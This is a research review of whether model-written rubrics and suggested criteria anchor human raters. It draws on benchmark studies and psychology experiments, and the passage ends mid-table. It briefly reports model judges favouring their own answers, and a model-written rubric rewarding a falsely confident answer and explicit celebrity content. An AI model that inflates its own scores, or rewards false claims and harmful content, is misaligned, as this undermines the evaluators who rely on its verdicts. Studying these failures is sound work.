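# Do model-written rubrics and suggested criteria anchor human raters?

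## What are model-written rubrics, and where do human raters meet them?

A rubric is a list of criteria, often with point values, used to score an answer. Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to mark essays. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use rubrics to judge medical advice, research reports, slide decks and computer code, and they often have a language model draft the list. A model-written rubric is one that a language model drafted, even if a person later edited it. People still apply or correct many of these rubrics, or check scores based on them.

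Developers use human judgments to train and test language models. In training, raters (people who score, label or compare model outputs) typically see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a second model to predict those choices, and adjust the language model until its answers get high predicted ratings. In testing, developers use raters' verdicts to rank competing models. They also compare these verdicts with those of model judges, which are language models that score or compare outputs in place of people, to check how well the judges perform.

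For years the usual rating was a holistic judgment, meaning one overall verdict with no separate criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the move away from it to the period up to 2023. Single scores gave developers little idea why a model had succeeded or failed, and models such as GPT-4 had become good enough to apply explicit criteria. Single scores were also criticized as noisy. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which yes-or-no checklists gave steadier scores and more agreement than overall ratings on a scale. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used records of AI coding sessions that averaged 49,400 tokens (word fragments), and the longer the record, the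 more easily one overall score can hide a serious error.

Some rubrics apply the same few headings, such as accuracy and completeness, to a whole dataset, while a per-item rubric is specific to one prompt. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compared the two kinds on health questions and found that model judges often credited good and bad answers alike under the broad headings, which produced many ties. Per-item criteria separated the answers better, but the test was easy because the bad answers came from a model that had tried to satisfy criteria for unrelated questions.

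### A rubric at work

People wrote HealthBench, the best-known collection of per-item rubrics, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical dialogues. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria apply to many. The criteria describe content that a good answer should include or avoid. Physicians also graded 29,511 model responses against the consensus criteria, and researchers use those grades to test model judges. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI search summaries, did so before applying HealthBench rubrics to the summaries.

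In one HealthBench prompt, a person in labour at a small rural health post with no advanced equipment or surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric has fourteen criteria. Six of them appear below in shortened form, with verdicts for an imagined answer.

| Criterion | Points | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Explains that staff will arrange an urgent transfer if something goes wrong | +10 | Yes |
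| Names common complications, such as breech position or cord prolapse | +8 | No |
| Lists serious warning signs, such as heavy bleeding | +9 | Yes |
| Stresses that time is critical | +9 | No |
| Fails to advise calling for help and preparing for transfer | −10 | No |
| Advises pulling hard on the baby's head if the shoulders are stuck | −10 | Yes |

A "yes" on a negative criterion means that the fault is present. The score is the points earned divided by the positive points available. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, write it as

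s = Σ wₖvₖ / Σ max(wₖ, 0)

where wₖ is the point value of criterion k, and vₖ is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it does not. The imagined answer earns 10 + 9 − 10 = 9 points out of a possible 10 + 8 + 9 + 9 = 36, for a score of 0.25.

Dhole and Agichtein also had a language model, Qwen3-14B, draft a rubric for the same prompt without seeing any examples. It wrote five criteria with positive points, totaling 17, and five with negative points, totaling −17. All five negative criteria describe things that a good answer does, such as not playing down the urgency, so an answer that meets all ten criteria scores (17 − 17)/17, or zero, if a judge applies the formula literally. A human editor would probably notice the mistake and reverse the signs. Across 300 test prompts, physicians' own answers averaged −0.035 under rubrics drafted this way, against 0.366 under the physicians' rubrics.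 Mistakes like this may explain part of the gap.

### Why models do the drafting

Expert rubrics are slow and expensive to write. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians wrote 1,646 rubrics for 823 cases, and Tkachenko and colleagues note that a dataset can require hundreds of physicians or bankers. Training increases the demand because every training prompt needs its own rubric. Tkachenko and colleagues trained a model on 1,204 health prompts, using their software to generate rubrics that physicians would otherwise have had to write. Criteria also have to be replaced with harder ones once every model passes them, because they no longer distinguish one answer from another.

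Few developers of these methods want to remove the expert entirely. Tkachenko and colleagues describe their generated rubrics as far from perfect and recommend that experts always review and improve them, which they still expect to save an enormous amount of time over writing rubrics from scratch. This editing is one of three places where human judgment and model-written criteria meet.

### Three points of contact

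**Scoring with the rubric in view.** A rater reads an answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. Peng and colleagues used this arrangement in 2026 to build a benchmark of 2,458 cases. Annotators saw the output, one criterion and the prompt or context, and answered yes or no. Two groups worked separately and agreed on 90.4% of cases. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.81 out of a maximum of 1. The criteria came from datasets in which people had written or validated them.

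The same arrangement works with a model-drafted list. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes a 2025 proposal by Shi and colleagues in which a model drafts the rubric, experts refine it once, and everyone then judges by the refined version. Sharing the rubric significantly raised agreement among the human raters. The raters may have understood the task better, or they may all have leaned toward the same list. Either would raise agreement, so the agreement figure alone can't distinguish between them.

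Human experts sometimes edit rubrics that a model has drafted. For *PPT-EVAL* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 120 PowerPoint tasks for AI agents that operate a computer through its screen, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 drafted the rubrics. Six human experts then revised them in two rounds, exchanging files for the second. The work took about 150 hours, or roughly 75 minutes per task, and the experts had to fix more than 81% of the drafts.

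Some drafts left out necessary checks. One task called for a three-column slide layout, with the content rearranged to fit and a new column on the difference between two forms of an eye condition. The draft checked only the layout setting, so an expert added checks for the rearranged content and the new column. Another draft gave credit only if every instance of the word "Liability" in a presentation was replaced, and an expert changed it to give partial credit based on the share replaced. The scoring differs from HealthBench's. Each rubric is a tree of checks, and failures on minor checks can lower the average for the critical ones by at most 0.3.

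To test the finished rubrics, Gandhi and colleagues had their annotators make trial files at various stages of completion, then compared the rubric scores with the scores each stage should earn. The two rankings matched well, with a Kendall correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean identical order). But the annotators appear to be the same people who had revised the rubrics, so the correlation doesn't measure how well the rubrics match the judgment of someone who never saw the drafts.

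Editors in other projects kept more of the model's draft. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (2025), software developers refined rubrics for judging bug fixes. They removed needless requirements from 31 rubrics and corrected errors in 9, but no draft needed a complete rewrite. At Meta, Chen and colleagues found that a general pool of annotators could not improve on the model's rubrics, and gave the job to a small in-house team. Light editing may mean that the drafts were good, or that the editors accepted a structure they would never have chosen themselves. Telling which is true would require comparing the edited rubrics with ones that experts wrote from scratch for the same items.

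Some human raters review the verdicts of a model judge that has already applied the criteria. For *FinReasoning* (2026), a benchmark of financial research reporting, two experts received the question, a reference answer, the model's answer, the rubric and the judge's output, and marked that output valid or invalid. *Not What, But How* (2026) used a simpler layout, a spreadsheet with the model judge's label for each characteristic of an answer next to a drop-down menu offering "correct" or "incorrect".

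Evaluation software now builds this kind of review into routine work. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite the user's criteria into prompts for the judges, then displays the judges' verdicts beside highlighted evidence. *OASIS* (2026), which grades human learners rather than AI models, has a button for accepting many machine scores at once. A reviewer who disagrees has to override each score separately and add a comment, so agreeing is much less work than disagreeing.

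Some teams keep human grading separate from automated grading. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026), three trained annotators wrote their own rubrics for a subset of the benchmark's questions and graded the answers before they saw any automated rubric or score.

### What would count as anchoring

Anchoring occurs when a person's judgment is pulled toward something they saw before making it. Automation bias is the related tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads to commission errors, where a person accepts something wrong because the machine suggested it, and omission errors, where they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

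An example from Peng and colleagues shows how easily a commission error could arise. A coding assistant refuses to reveal a secret key but discloses one of its hidden instructions in the refusal. The criterion is whether the assistant avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The model judge's verdict is yes, on the grounds that the assistant protected the key, but the correct verdict is no. A reviewer who reads the judge's plausible reason and clicks "correct" has made a commission error.

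Experiments on anchoring often use a number as the anchor. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested models rather than people. It had a model grade an answer from 0 to 5 after seeing an earlier score, drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. The anchor and the grade were on the same scale, so any effect of the anchor was simple to define. A rubric alone gives the rater no such number, because its point values weight the criteria and don't measure how good a particular answer is.

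A rubric can still determine what the rater looks at. The question is whether a model-written list moves raters' verdicts away from what they would have been without it and toward the drafting model's priorities. A change in verdicts alone would not answer this, because every rubric, including those physicians write, is meant to change how people judge. We also need to know which way the verdicts moved and whether a competent rater who had never seen the list would endorse the change.

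Removing a single criterion from the health-post rubric, the one about pulling on the baby's head, more than doubles the imagined answer's score, from 0.25 to 0.53 (19 of 36 points). The list that Qwen3-14B drafted for this prompt has no such criterion, only a general line about managing complications at home. A rater could judge every line on that list correctly without being prompted to examine the most dangerous sentence in the answer.

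## What do model-written criteria emphasise, and what do they leave out?

Anchoring on a model's criteria would do little harm if careful people listed the same ones, because raters would reach much the same verdicts anyway. The harm depends on how much the two kinds of list differ and whether the differences change which answer wins. Researchers have compared the lists on both points, but mostly with models as the judges applying them.

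### The gap in RubricBench

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) made the most direct comparison. The researchers took 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets in which people had already marked one answer as better. About 60% of the prompts are general chat or coding, and the rest cover science and mathematics, instruction following and safety. The researchers kept only difficult pairs. In some, the prompt has several requirements, including unstated ones. In others, a careless judge would tend to pick the worse answer because it is more neatly formatted, more confident in tone or at least 1.5 times as long.

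For each prompt, two annotators separately wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the candidate answers, so they could not tailor their lists to an answer they liked. A senior reviewer merged the two lists and kept only the criteria on which the annotators agreed. Most finished rubrics have four to six criteria.

Model judges then picked the better answer in each pair under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric the judge had written from the prompt, and with the human rubric. The table shows how often each judge's choice matched the human choice.

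| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Gain from human over own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 points |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 points |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 points |
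| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 points |

Without a rubric, two judges scored below the 50% expected from guessing, which is unsurprising given how many of the pairs are misleading. Writing a rubric first raised DeepSeek-v3.2's score by 19 points, but the other judges' scores by only 2 to 7. Replacing that rubric with the human one, and changing nothing else in the procedure, added about 27 points for most judges.

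The comparison was slightly uneven, since the human rubrics had been reviewed and the models' had not. But Gemini-3-Flash stayed at about 57% however many rubrics it sampled, and rounds of self-revision made almost no difference. With just two criteria drawn at random from each human rubric, the same judge reached 75.4%. The choice of pairs is a more serious limitation. Zhang and colleagues looked for cases that expose weak judging, so the gap is probably smaller on everyday prompts.

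### Counting the criteria that match

Zhang and colleagues also compared the lists line by line. Suppose a human rubric has M criteria and a model-written rubric for the same prompt has K. Let H be the number of human criteria that at least one model criterion matches, and U the number of model criteria that match no human criterion. Then

rubric recall = H / M

hallucination rate = U / K

In a hypothetical example, a prompt asks for a half-day walking tour for a group of elderly visitors. The human rubric has four criteria: the tour fits into half a day, the stops are in walking order, there are rest breaks, and the route avoids stairs. The model's rubric shares the first two and adds three others: each stop has some historical background, the plan has headings, and the tour suits the group. Recall is therefore 2/4, or 50%, and the hallucination rate is 3/5, or 60%.

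"The tour suits the group" is too broad to match the criterion about rest breaks, though it arguably covers them. The researchers count two criteria as a match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same answers. A looser rule that matched these two would raise recall to 75% and cut the hallucination rate to 40%.

Five published methods for generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and their hallucination rates ranged from 54% to 76%. CheckEval, which starts from broad criteria that people have chosen, recovered the most. RocketEval produced the shortest lists, averaging 4.4 criteria, and had the lowest hallucination rate, but it recovered only 35% of the human criteria.

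"Hallucination" is a harsh name for what the second formula measures, because a model criterion with no human counterpart may be irrelevant or may be a good idea that the annotators missed. The matching was also imperfect. A language model did it, and human experts agreed with 79% of the 200 decisions they checked.

### Criteria that models miss

The omissions matter most when the best answer does not do what the user literally asked. Zhang and colleagues describe a request for Java code that converts database queries from one system to another and handles "all the cases". Covering every case is unrealistic, and the human rubric rewards an answer that says so and defines a workable subset. The model's rubric required full coverage, along with particular software libraries that the user never mentioned. Under that rubric, an answer that falsely claimed to cover everything passed and the honest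 answer failed.

Another user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the missing rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so an answer that assumed 3% scored higher than one that asked. In a third case, a user wanted a fetishistic description of a real celebrity's body, and the model's criteria required the details even though the human criteria required a refusal.

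These examples are illustrations, and the researchers don't count how often each kind of omission occurs. The safety results suggest that missing refusal criteria are common, at least in the roughly 80 safety pairs. DeepSeek-v3.2 chose correctly in 31.3% of these pairs with its own rubric and in 95.0% with the human one. It scored 33.8% with no rubric, so writing one did not create the error. Its rubric repeated an omission the model was already making, and a person using that rubric would get no warning of it.

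Model-written criteria are also somewhat more rigid. Zhang and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Haiku score individual criteria from 1 to 5 for how strict they were and how much the user's request called for them. It gave the highest strictness score to 12.8% of model-written criteria and 7.7% of human ones, and the lowest necessity score to 17.9% and 10.1%. Most criteria of both kinds fell between these extremes, and the average necessity scores were close, at 3.68 for model-written criteria and 3.83 for human ones.

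In medicine, model-written rubrics tend to leave out specific criteria. When Dhole and Agichtein had Qwen3-14B draft health rubrics without examples, 56% of the physicians' criteria had no counterpart in the drafts, even with a low bar for similarity. About the same share of the model's criteria had no counterpart among the physicians'. In the health-post case from the previous section, the draft covered urgency and transfer in general terms but left out how to work with the local staff while waiting for transport.

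### Evidence of closer agreement

Other comparisons found much more overlap. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, had GPT-4o write checklists and compared some of them by hand with human-written ones. Of the 158 generated items, 104 (66%) had an equivalent in the human-written ones.

They also looked for items that made automatic scoring worse, calling an item "negative" if removing it brought a small model judge's scores closer to those of human raters. On inspection, 177 of the 204 most harmful items were reasonable things to check, and 77% of those 177 overlapped with human-written criteria. The problem may therefore lie partly in the human scores, since noisy scores can make a sensible criterion look harmful. On one of the two datasets, the correlation between expert raters' scores was only 0.35 for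 the easier tasks and 0.52 for the harder ones, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

Part of the disagreement with RubricBench comes from its stricter matching rule. The prompts probably matter too. One prompt in Furuhashi and colleagues' dataset is a request for a recommendation letter of about 250 words, and any competent checklist will include the length. Overlap should be high when a prompt states its requirements and lower when the evaluator has to supply them.

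However, models can evidently identify requirements that the prompt leaves unstated. The items found only in GPT-4o's checklists often covered relevant points of this kind, while the items found only in human checklists mostly concerned the format of the output. In the RubricBench examples, the models failed more narrowly, by not addressing whether the task should be done as asked.

Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026), in *Learning to Judge*, also found considerable overlap, but for broad criteria that apply to a whole dataset. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3, a description of each of four tasks and asked for evaluation criteria. Depending on the model, 67% to 92% of the distinct criteria corresponded to ones that people had used. It is easier to agree on broad criteria such as "coherence" and "relevance" than on specific ones such as rest breaks in a walking tour.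 The percentage also doesn't measure omissions, because a model that named only two criteria, both used by people, would score 100% even if it missed four others.

### Differences between models

Siro and colleagues mainly asked whether models share a standard. For judging dialogue, GPT-4o proposed criteria such as depth, creativity, humor and politeness, while Llama's criteria focused more on fluency and understanding of context. When other models applied these criteria to the same dialogues, their scores agreed moderately to well, but for summaries of biomedical papers, agreement was close to zero on most criteria. The researchers conclude that each model consistently applies its own "evaluation dialect", which other models do not share.

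Their figures support only part of this. Models were no more consistent with their own criteria than with human criteria. Averaged over all models and datasets, they gave the same score with and without worked examples about 69% of the time using their own criteria and about 71% using human criteria. When models used human criteria on the biomedical summaries, their scores had little correlation with human scores (−0.09 to 0.30), so they may have been poor judges of biomedical text whoever wrote the rubric.

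The difference in content still matters for human raters, because someone rating a chatbot with GPT-4o's list has to consider humor and someone using Llama's list does not. If raters do rely on the list, a team's choice of drafting model would affect which way their ratings shift.

### Attempts to improve the drafts

Dhole and Agichtein improved their rubrics by showing the model rubrics that physicians had written for 20 similar questions. The share of physicians' criteria that the drafts missed fell from 56% to 41%. But the criteria in the new drafts overlapped more, and overlapping criteria give one concern extra weight in the total score.

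The researchers also checked whether the generated rubrics ranked physicians' answers in the same order as the physicians' rubrics did. The rank correlation was 0.43 when the model was given no examples, 0.47 when it was given example rubrics for randomly chosen questions, and 0.55 when the example rubrics were for similar questions. Random examples raised the very low average score reported earlier to about the level obtained with the physicians' rubrics, presumably because they taught the model how to use negative points, but they barely improved the ranking. Most of the remaining disagreement therefore seems to come from what the criteria say rather than from their format.

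Tkachenko and colleagues took another route with Rubricon, which needs no human rubrics as examples. The software has a model draft five rubrics for a prompt, then tests them on sample answers from a stronger and a weaker model. For each criterion it calculates

edge = pass rate of the stronger model's answers − pass rate of the weaker model's answers

If 80% of the stronger answers and 30% of the weaker ones meet a criterion, its edge is 0.5. Rubricon keeps the draft with the highest average edge and looks for gaps in it. For example, a model writes an answer that meets every criterion, and another model call finds what that answer still lacks. Rubricon then removes criteria that weaker answers meet clearly more often than stronger ones, and any that an evasive answer could meet.

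Tkachenko and colleagues ranked answers from eight models under the generated rubrics and under expert rubrics. The correlation between the two rankings, averaged over four benchmarks, was 0.364 for the selected first drafts and 0.428 after two rounds of refinement, compared with 0.393 for the best rival method. On RubricBench, Rubricon's rubrics favored the answer that people preferred in 59.8% of pairs, excluding pairs with nearly equal scores. That is a small improvement, still far below the 82% to 85% that most judges reached with human rubrics.

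Selecting drafts by this edge may also favour some of the stronger model's habits. If that model tends to attempt impossible tasks, a criterion that rewards admitting a task is impossible will have little or no edge, so it will not help a draft get selected. GPT-5.1 wrote both the drafts and the stronger answers, and newer models may do better at both.

### Bias that a good list does not remove

Even a rubric with the right criteria can produce skewed verdicts if a model applies it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether model judges favor their own answers. They used criteria that a program can check, such as a requirement that a text contain no commas, so they knew when a verdict was wrong. They then divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failing answers by the rate at which it wrongly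 passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 would mean no favoritism, while rates of 12% and 8%, for example, would give a ratio of 1.5.

On programming tasks, most of the twelve judges had ratios above 1. GPT-5's ratio was 20, but it compares two small rates because GPT-5 made few errors of any kind. On HealthBench, where many criteria are matters of opinion, GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 extra points out of 100 relative to its treatment of other models, and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11. The Llama models showed no such favoritism there. The HealthBench figures are less certain because the reference verdicts came from a vote among five models.

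People or programs had written all of these criteria, so the bias arose when the judges applied them. This matters when a person reviews a judge's verdicts, because a team could give its judge an excellent human-written rubric and still show reviewers suggestions that favor the judge's own answers.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict a judge's verdicts from the text of the criterion, without the answer. It did better than chance on HealthBench and on a set of research questions. This isn't necessarily a problem, because most answers will fail a criterion that demands a rare detail, and that verdict is easy to predict without reading the answer.

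To rule this out, the researchers kept the criterion the same and replaced an answer written to meet it with one written to violate it. The judge changed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When they kept the answer and reversed the meaning of the criterion, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and another small model wrote the reversed versions, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current judges. The results show that a judge can return a verdict for every criterion even when its verdicts depend little on the answer. Nobody has run the same test on human raters.

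### When people use the lists

All the accuracy and correlation figures so far come from model judges. A model-written list can lead these judges to the wrong answer, but a person might notice that a criterion is silly or remember one that is missing. Only Zhang and colleagues had people judge the same pairs with both human-written and model-written rubrics. Two annotators experienced in evaluating language models compared the answers in 100 randomly chosen RubricBench pairs. They picked the better answer 92% of the time with the human rubrics and 61% of the time with Gemini's. Gemini's own accuracy as a judge fell by a similar amount, from 83% to 54%.

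A 31-point drop is much too large to be chance, even with only 100 pairs. The people did slightly better than Gemini with the same poor lists, but their general ability to judge did not protect them.

Anchoring's share of the drop is harder to determine. The annotators had to judge by the list they were given, so some of their errors may have come from following instructions. A rater might think that an answer should have asked for the interest rate, but reward the arithmetic because the list says to, without changing their mind about which answer is better. The study also had no unassisted baseline. The two annotators might have scored 90% without any list, which would mean Gemini's rubrics lowered their scores substantially, or 60%, which would mean Gemini's rubrics had no effect and the human ones helped a great deal. The researchers also don't report whether the annotators made the same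 mistakes as Gemini, which would be expected if the rubrics had pulled them toward the model's priorities.

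## How can a list of criteria change a judgment?

The annotators who did badly with Gemini's rubrics may only have been following instructions. But a list can also change what people think, and psychologists and survey researchers studied several ways this happens long before language models wrote rubrics. Only one of these, in which people's judgments shift toward a number they have seen, is anchoring in the strict sense. The others change which considerations come to mind or how much weight each gets, and they can shift a verdict similarly without a number.

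### Numbers as anchors

The best-known anchoring experiment, reported in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), used a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. After the wheel stopped, participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, even though the number had nothing to do with the United Nations.

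In 1995 Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, introduced a way to measure the effect. A calibration group first estimated a set of quantities without seeing any anchor. The researchers used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors for new participants, who compared each quantity with one of the anchors before estimating it. The anchoring index is

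(median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or 0.36. Jacowitz and Kahneman's own questions averaged 0.49.

The index can also be computed for a single anchor, by dividing the anchored group's shift from the calibration group's median by the distance between that median and the anchor. Suppose the calibration group, working alone, gives an answer a median score of 60 out of 100, and raters who first see a model judge's score of 80 give it a median of 70. The index is (70 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.5.

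The anchoring effect has replicated well. Klein and colleagues (2014), in the first "Many Labs" project, repeated four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions in 36 samples and found larger effects than in the original. Quattrone and colleagues (1984) asked people whether the average temperature in San Francisco was above or below 558 degrees, and found that absurd anchors like this shifted estimates about as much as plausible ones.

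In all of these experiments, people had to compare the quantity with the anchor. The evidence is much weaker for numbers that people merely see. Critcher and Gilovich (2008) reported that a number in a product's name could shift estimates about the product, but Shanks and colleagues (2020) found little sign of such an effect. Reviewers merely see a criterion's point value, so it is probably a weak anchor at most. But a reviewer who has to accept or change a judge's score of 4 out of 5 is in much the same position as the participants in the wheel experiment.

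An anchor can also shift a number without changing the decision that depends on it. *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors* (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2007) found large effects of anchors on judgments of risk, but people who had seen a high anchor chose the same treatments as people who had seen a low one. Making the doctors accountable for their judgments did not reduce the anchoring. In rating work, a high anchor might raise the scores of two answers equally and leave their order unchanged. A study would then miss the anchoring if it recorded only which answer people prefer, and could exaggerate its practical importance if it recorded only scores.

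Psychologists disagree about why anchoring happens. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start at the anchor and adjust too little. Strack and Mussweiler, among others, later proposed that considering an anchor brings to mind evidence consistent with it. If they are right, a criterion might have a similar effect even though it contains no number. A rater asked whether an answer "shows empathy" will look for sympathetic phrases, and may then judge the answer warmer than it seemed on first reading. This extension of the theory is plausible, but the experiments with numerical anchors don't test it.

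### What the list leaves out

The clearest evidence on omissions comes from an experiment on how people judge why a car won't start. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein published it in 1978 and describe it in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). They showed college students a fault tree, a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

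Other students saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, ignition and mischief. The instructions warned them that the categories probably did not cover every possibility. Students who saw the full tree gave 19.5% to the starting system, 14.4% to ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to "all other problems". If the students with the shortened tree had noticed what was missing, they would have moved those three shares to "all other problems", bringing it to 46.8%, but they gave it 14.0%.

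The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average.

| Group | Missing branches | Share given to "other" | Share it should have received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

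Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, but their figures suggest the mechanics were a little more sensitive than that. When the same branches were missing, the students moved about 16% of the missing share to "other" and the mechanics about 41%. The groups of mechanics were small, but a later study had a similar result. In the first experiment of *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still did not fully correct for the omissions.

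Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found support for two explanations of the effect. People did not think of the missing causes, and the categories were ambiguous, so some missing causes could seem to belong under a branch that was still there. The students could reasonably have trusted the diagram and assumed that a branch an expert left out didn't matter much, but when the study varied how credible the tree's supposed origin was, credibility did not explain the effect.

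Both problems could arise with a rubric. If the list omits stairs, a rater judging a walking tour for elderly visitors may not think of them, or may assume that "the tour suits the group" covers them. Telling raters that the list is only a model's rough draft might not help much, if credibility matters as little here as it did for the fault trees. An "anything else?" box would probably help, but less than one might hope, since every participant in the fault-tree study had one.

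This is not anchoring in the strict sense, because participants saw no initial value to adjust from. In the terms used for work with machines, the resulting mistakes would be omission errors. The comparison with rating is limited, because the students had to recall causes from memory, while a rater has the whole answer to read. The rater can notice a dangerous sentence even if no criterion mentions it. Something absent from both the answer and the list, such as a question the assistant should have asked, is closer to the missing branches of the fault tree.

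### What the list puts in

Survey researchers have found that adding an item to a list can make it seem important. In 1987 Schuman and Scott asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Some respondents answered in their own words. Others saw a list of four problems that people rarely volunteer (the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalized abortion and pollution) and could choose one or name a different problem. One of the four was named by 2.4% of the people who answered in their own words, compared with 60% of those who saw the list.

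Leaving an item off a list can have the opposite effect. When Schuman and Presser ran a similar comparison in the winter of 1977, their list did not include the energy shortage, which had just become a serious worry. People answering the open question often named it, while those given the list hardly ever did. Effortmark's *Book review* of Schuman and Presser's *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* reports that open questions generally draw a much wider range of answers, including some that no researcher would have guessed.

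Respondents may take the list as a guide to the kind of answer the interviewer wants. They may also find it easier to choose a listed item than to think of another. Neither is anchoring in the strict sense, but as with anchoring, answers move toward what the researcher supplied. Raters using a rubric usually have even less freedom than these respondents did, because they must judge every criterion and often cannot add their own.

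Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, tested whether open answers capture the concerns that matter to people, and the results were favorable on balance. But another of Schuman and Scott's questions shows how open answers can mislead. Asked for the most important national or world event of the previous half century, only 1.4% of people volunteered the invention of the computer, while 29.9% chose it from a list of five events. Some may have picked it only because it was on the list. Others probably thought of "events" as wars and assassinations until the list reminded them that an invention could count, and for them the list gave the more considered answer. Likewise, a rubric that leads raters to penalize missing sources could be creating an artificial concern or reminding them of a real one.

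### Splitting one concern into several items

A list can distort a judgment even when it covers the right concerns. Decision analysts often ask people to build a value tree, which divides a goal into objectives and each objective into attributes, and then to weight the attributes. In principle, the number of attributes under an objective should not affect its total weight. Someone who gives comfort a weight of 0.3 when choosing a car should still give it 0.3 in total after dividing it into legroom and noise.

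In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) tested value trees that always had three objectives but specified them with three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the parts of the tree with more detail. This happened with several weighting methods, although the effect was somewhat smaller with methods that derived the weights from holistic judgments. The researchers suggested that spelling out an attribute makes it more noticeable and easier to bring to mind.

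Later work indicates that the bias is a tendency in groups, so a team cannot assume that every rater has it. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) argued from earlier data that averages over large groups cannot show how individuals behave, partly because averaging pushes weights toward equality. If one person weights two attributes 0.9 and 0.1 and another weights them 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.5 each, which describes neither person. In the experiment in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, splitting an attribute sometimes raised its weight and sometimes lowered it.

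That second paper suggests that much of the pattern arises because people's answers mostly reflect the order of their priorities and only partly the strength of them. Suppose someone gives accuracy 100 points and format 50, so format has a third of the weight. An analyst then splits format into headings and length. The person still thinks of each as "about half as important as accuracy" and gives each 50 points. Format now has 100 of the 200 points, or half the weight, although the person's opinion of it has not changed.

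*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (2007) proposes a model in which people start with equal weights for the attributes in each part of the tree, then adjust them toward their real preferences, but not far enough. If this is correct, the splitting bias is partly a form of anchoring, in which the layout of the list sets the anchor at an equal share for each item.

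### A worked example of shifting weights

The idea that weights drift toward the layout of a list can be written as a short formula. Let w₀ be the weights a rater would use without a rubric, and wᵣ the weights that the rubric implies if every item counts equally. The rater's weights with the rubric are then

w = (1 − λ)w₀ + λwᵣ

where λ is the fraction of the way that the rater moves toward the rubric. At λ = 0 the rubric has no effect, and at λ = 1 the rater has adopted its weights completely.

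Suppose a rater who cares mostly about accuracy is comparing two answers. Answer A is accurate but badly formatted. Answer B is less accurate but more complete, and it is perfectly formatted. The rubric has one item on accuracy, two on completeness and two on format.

| | Accuracy | Completeness | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater's own weights | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
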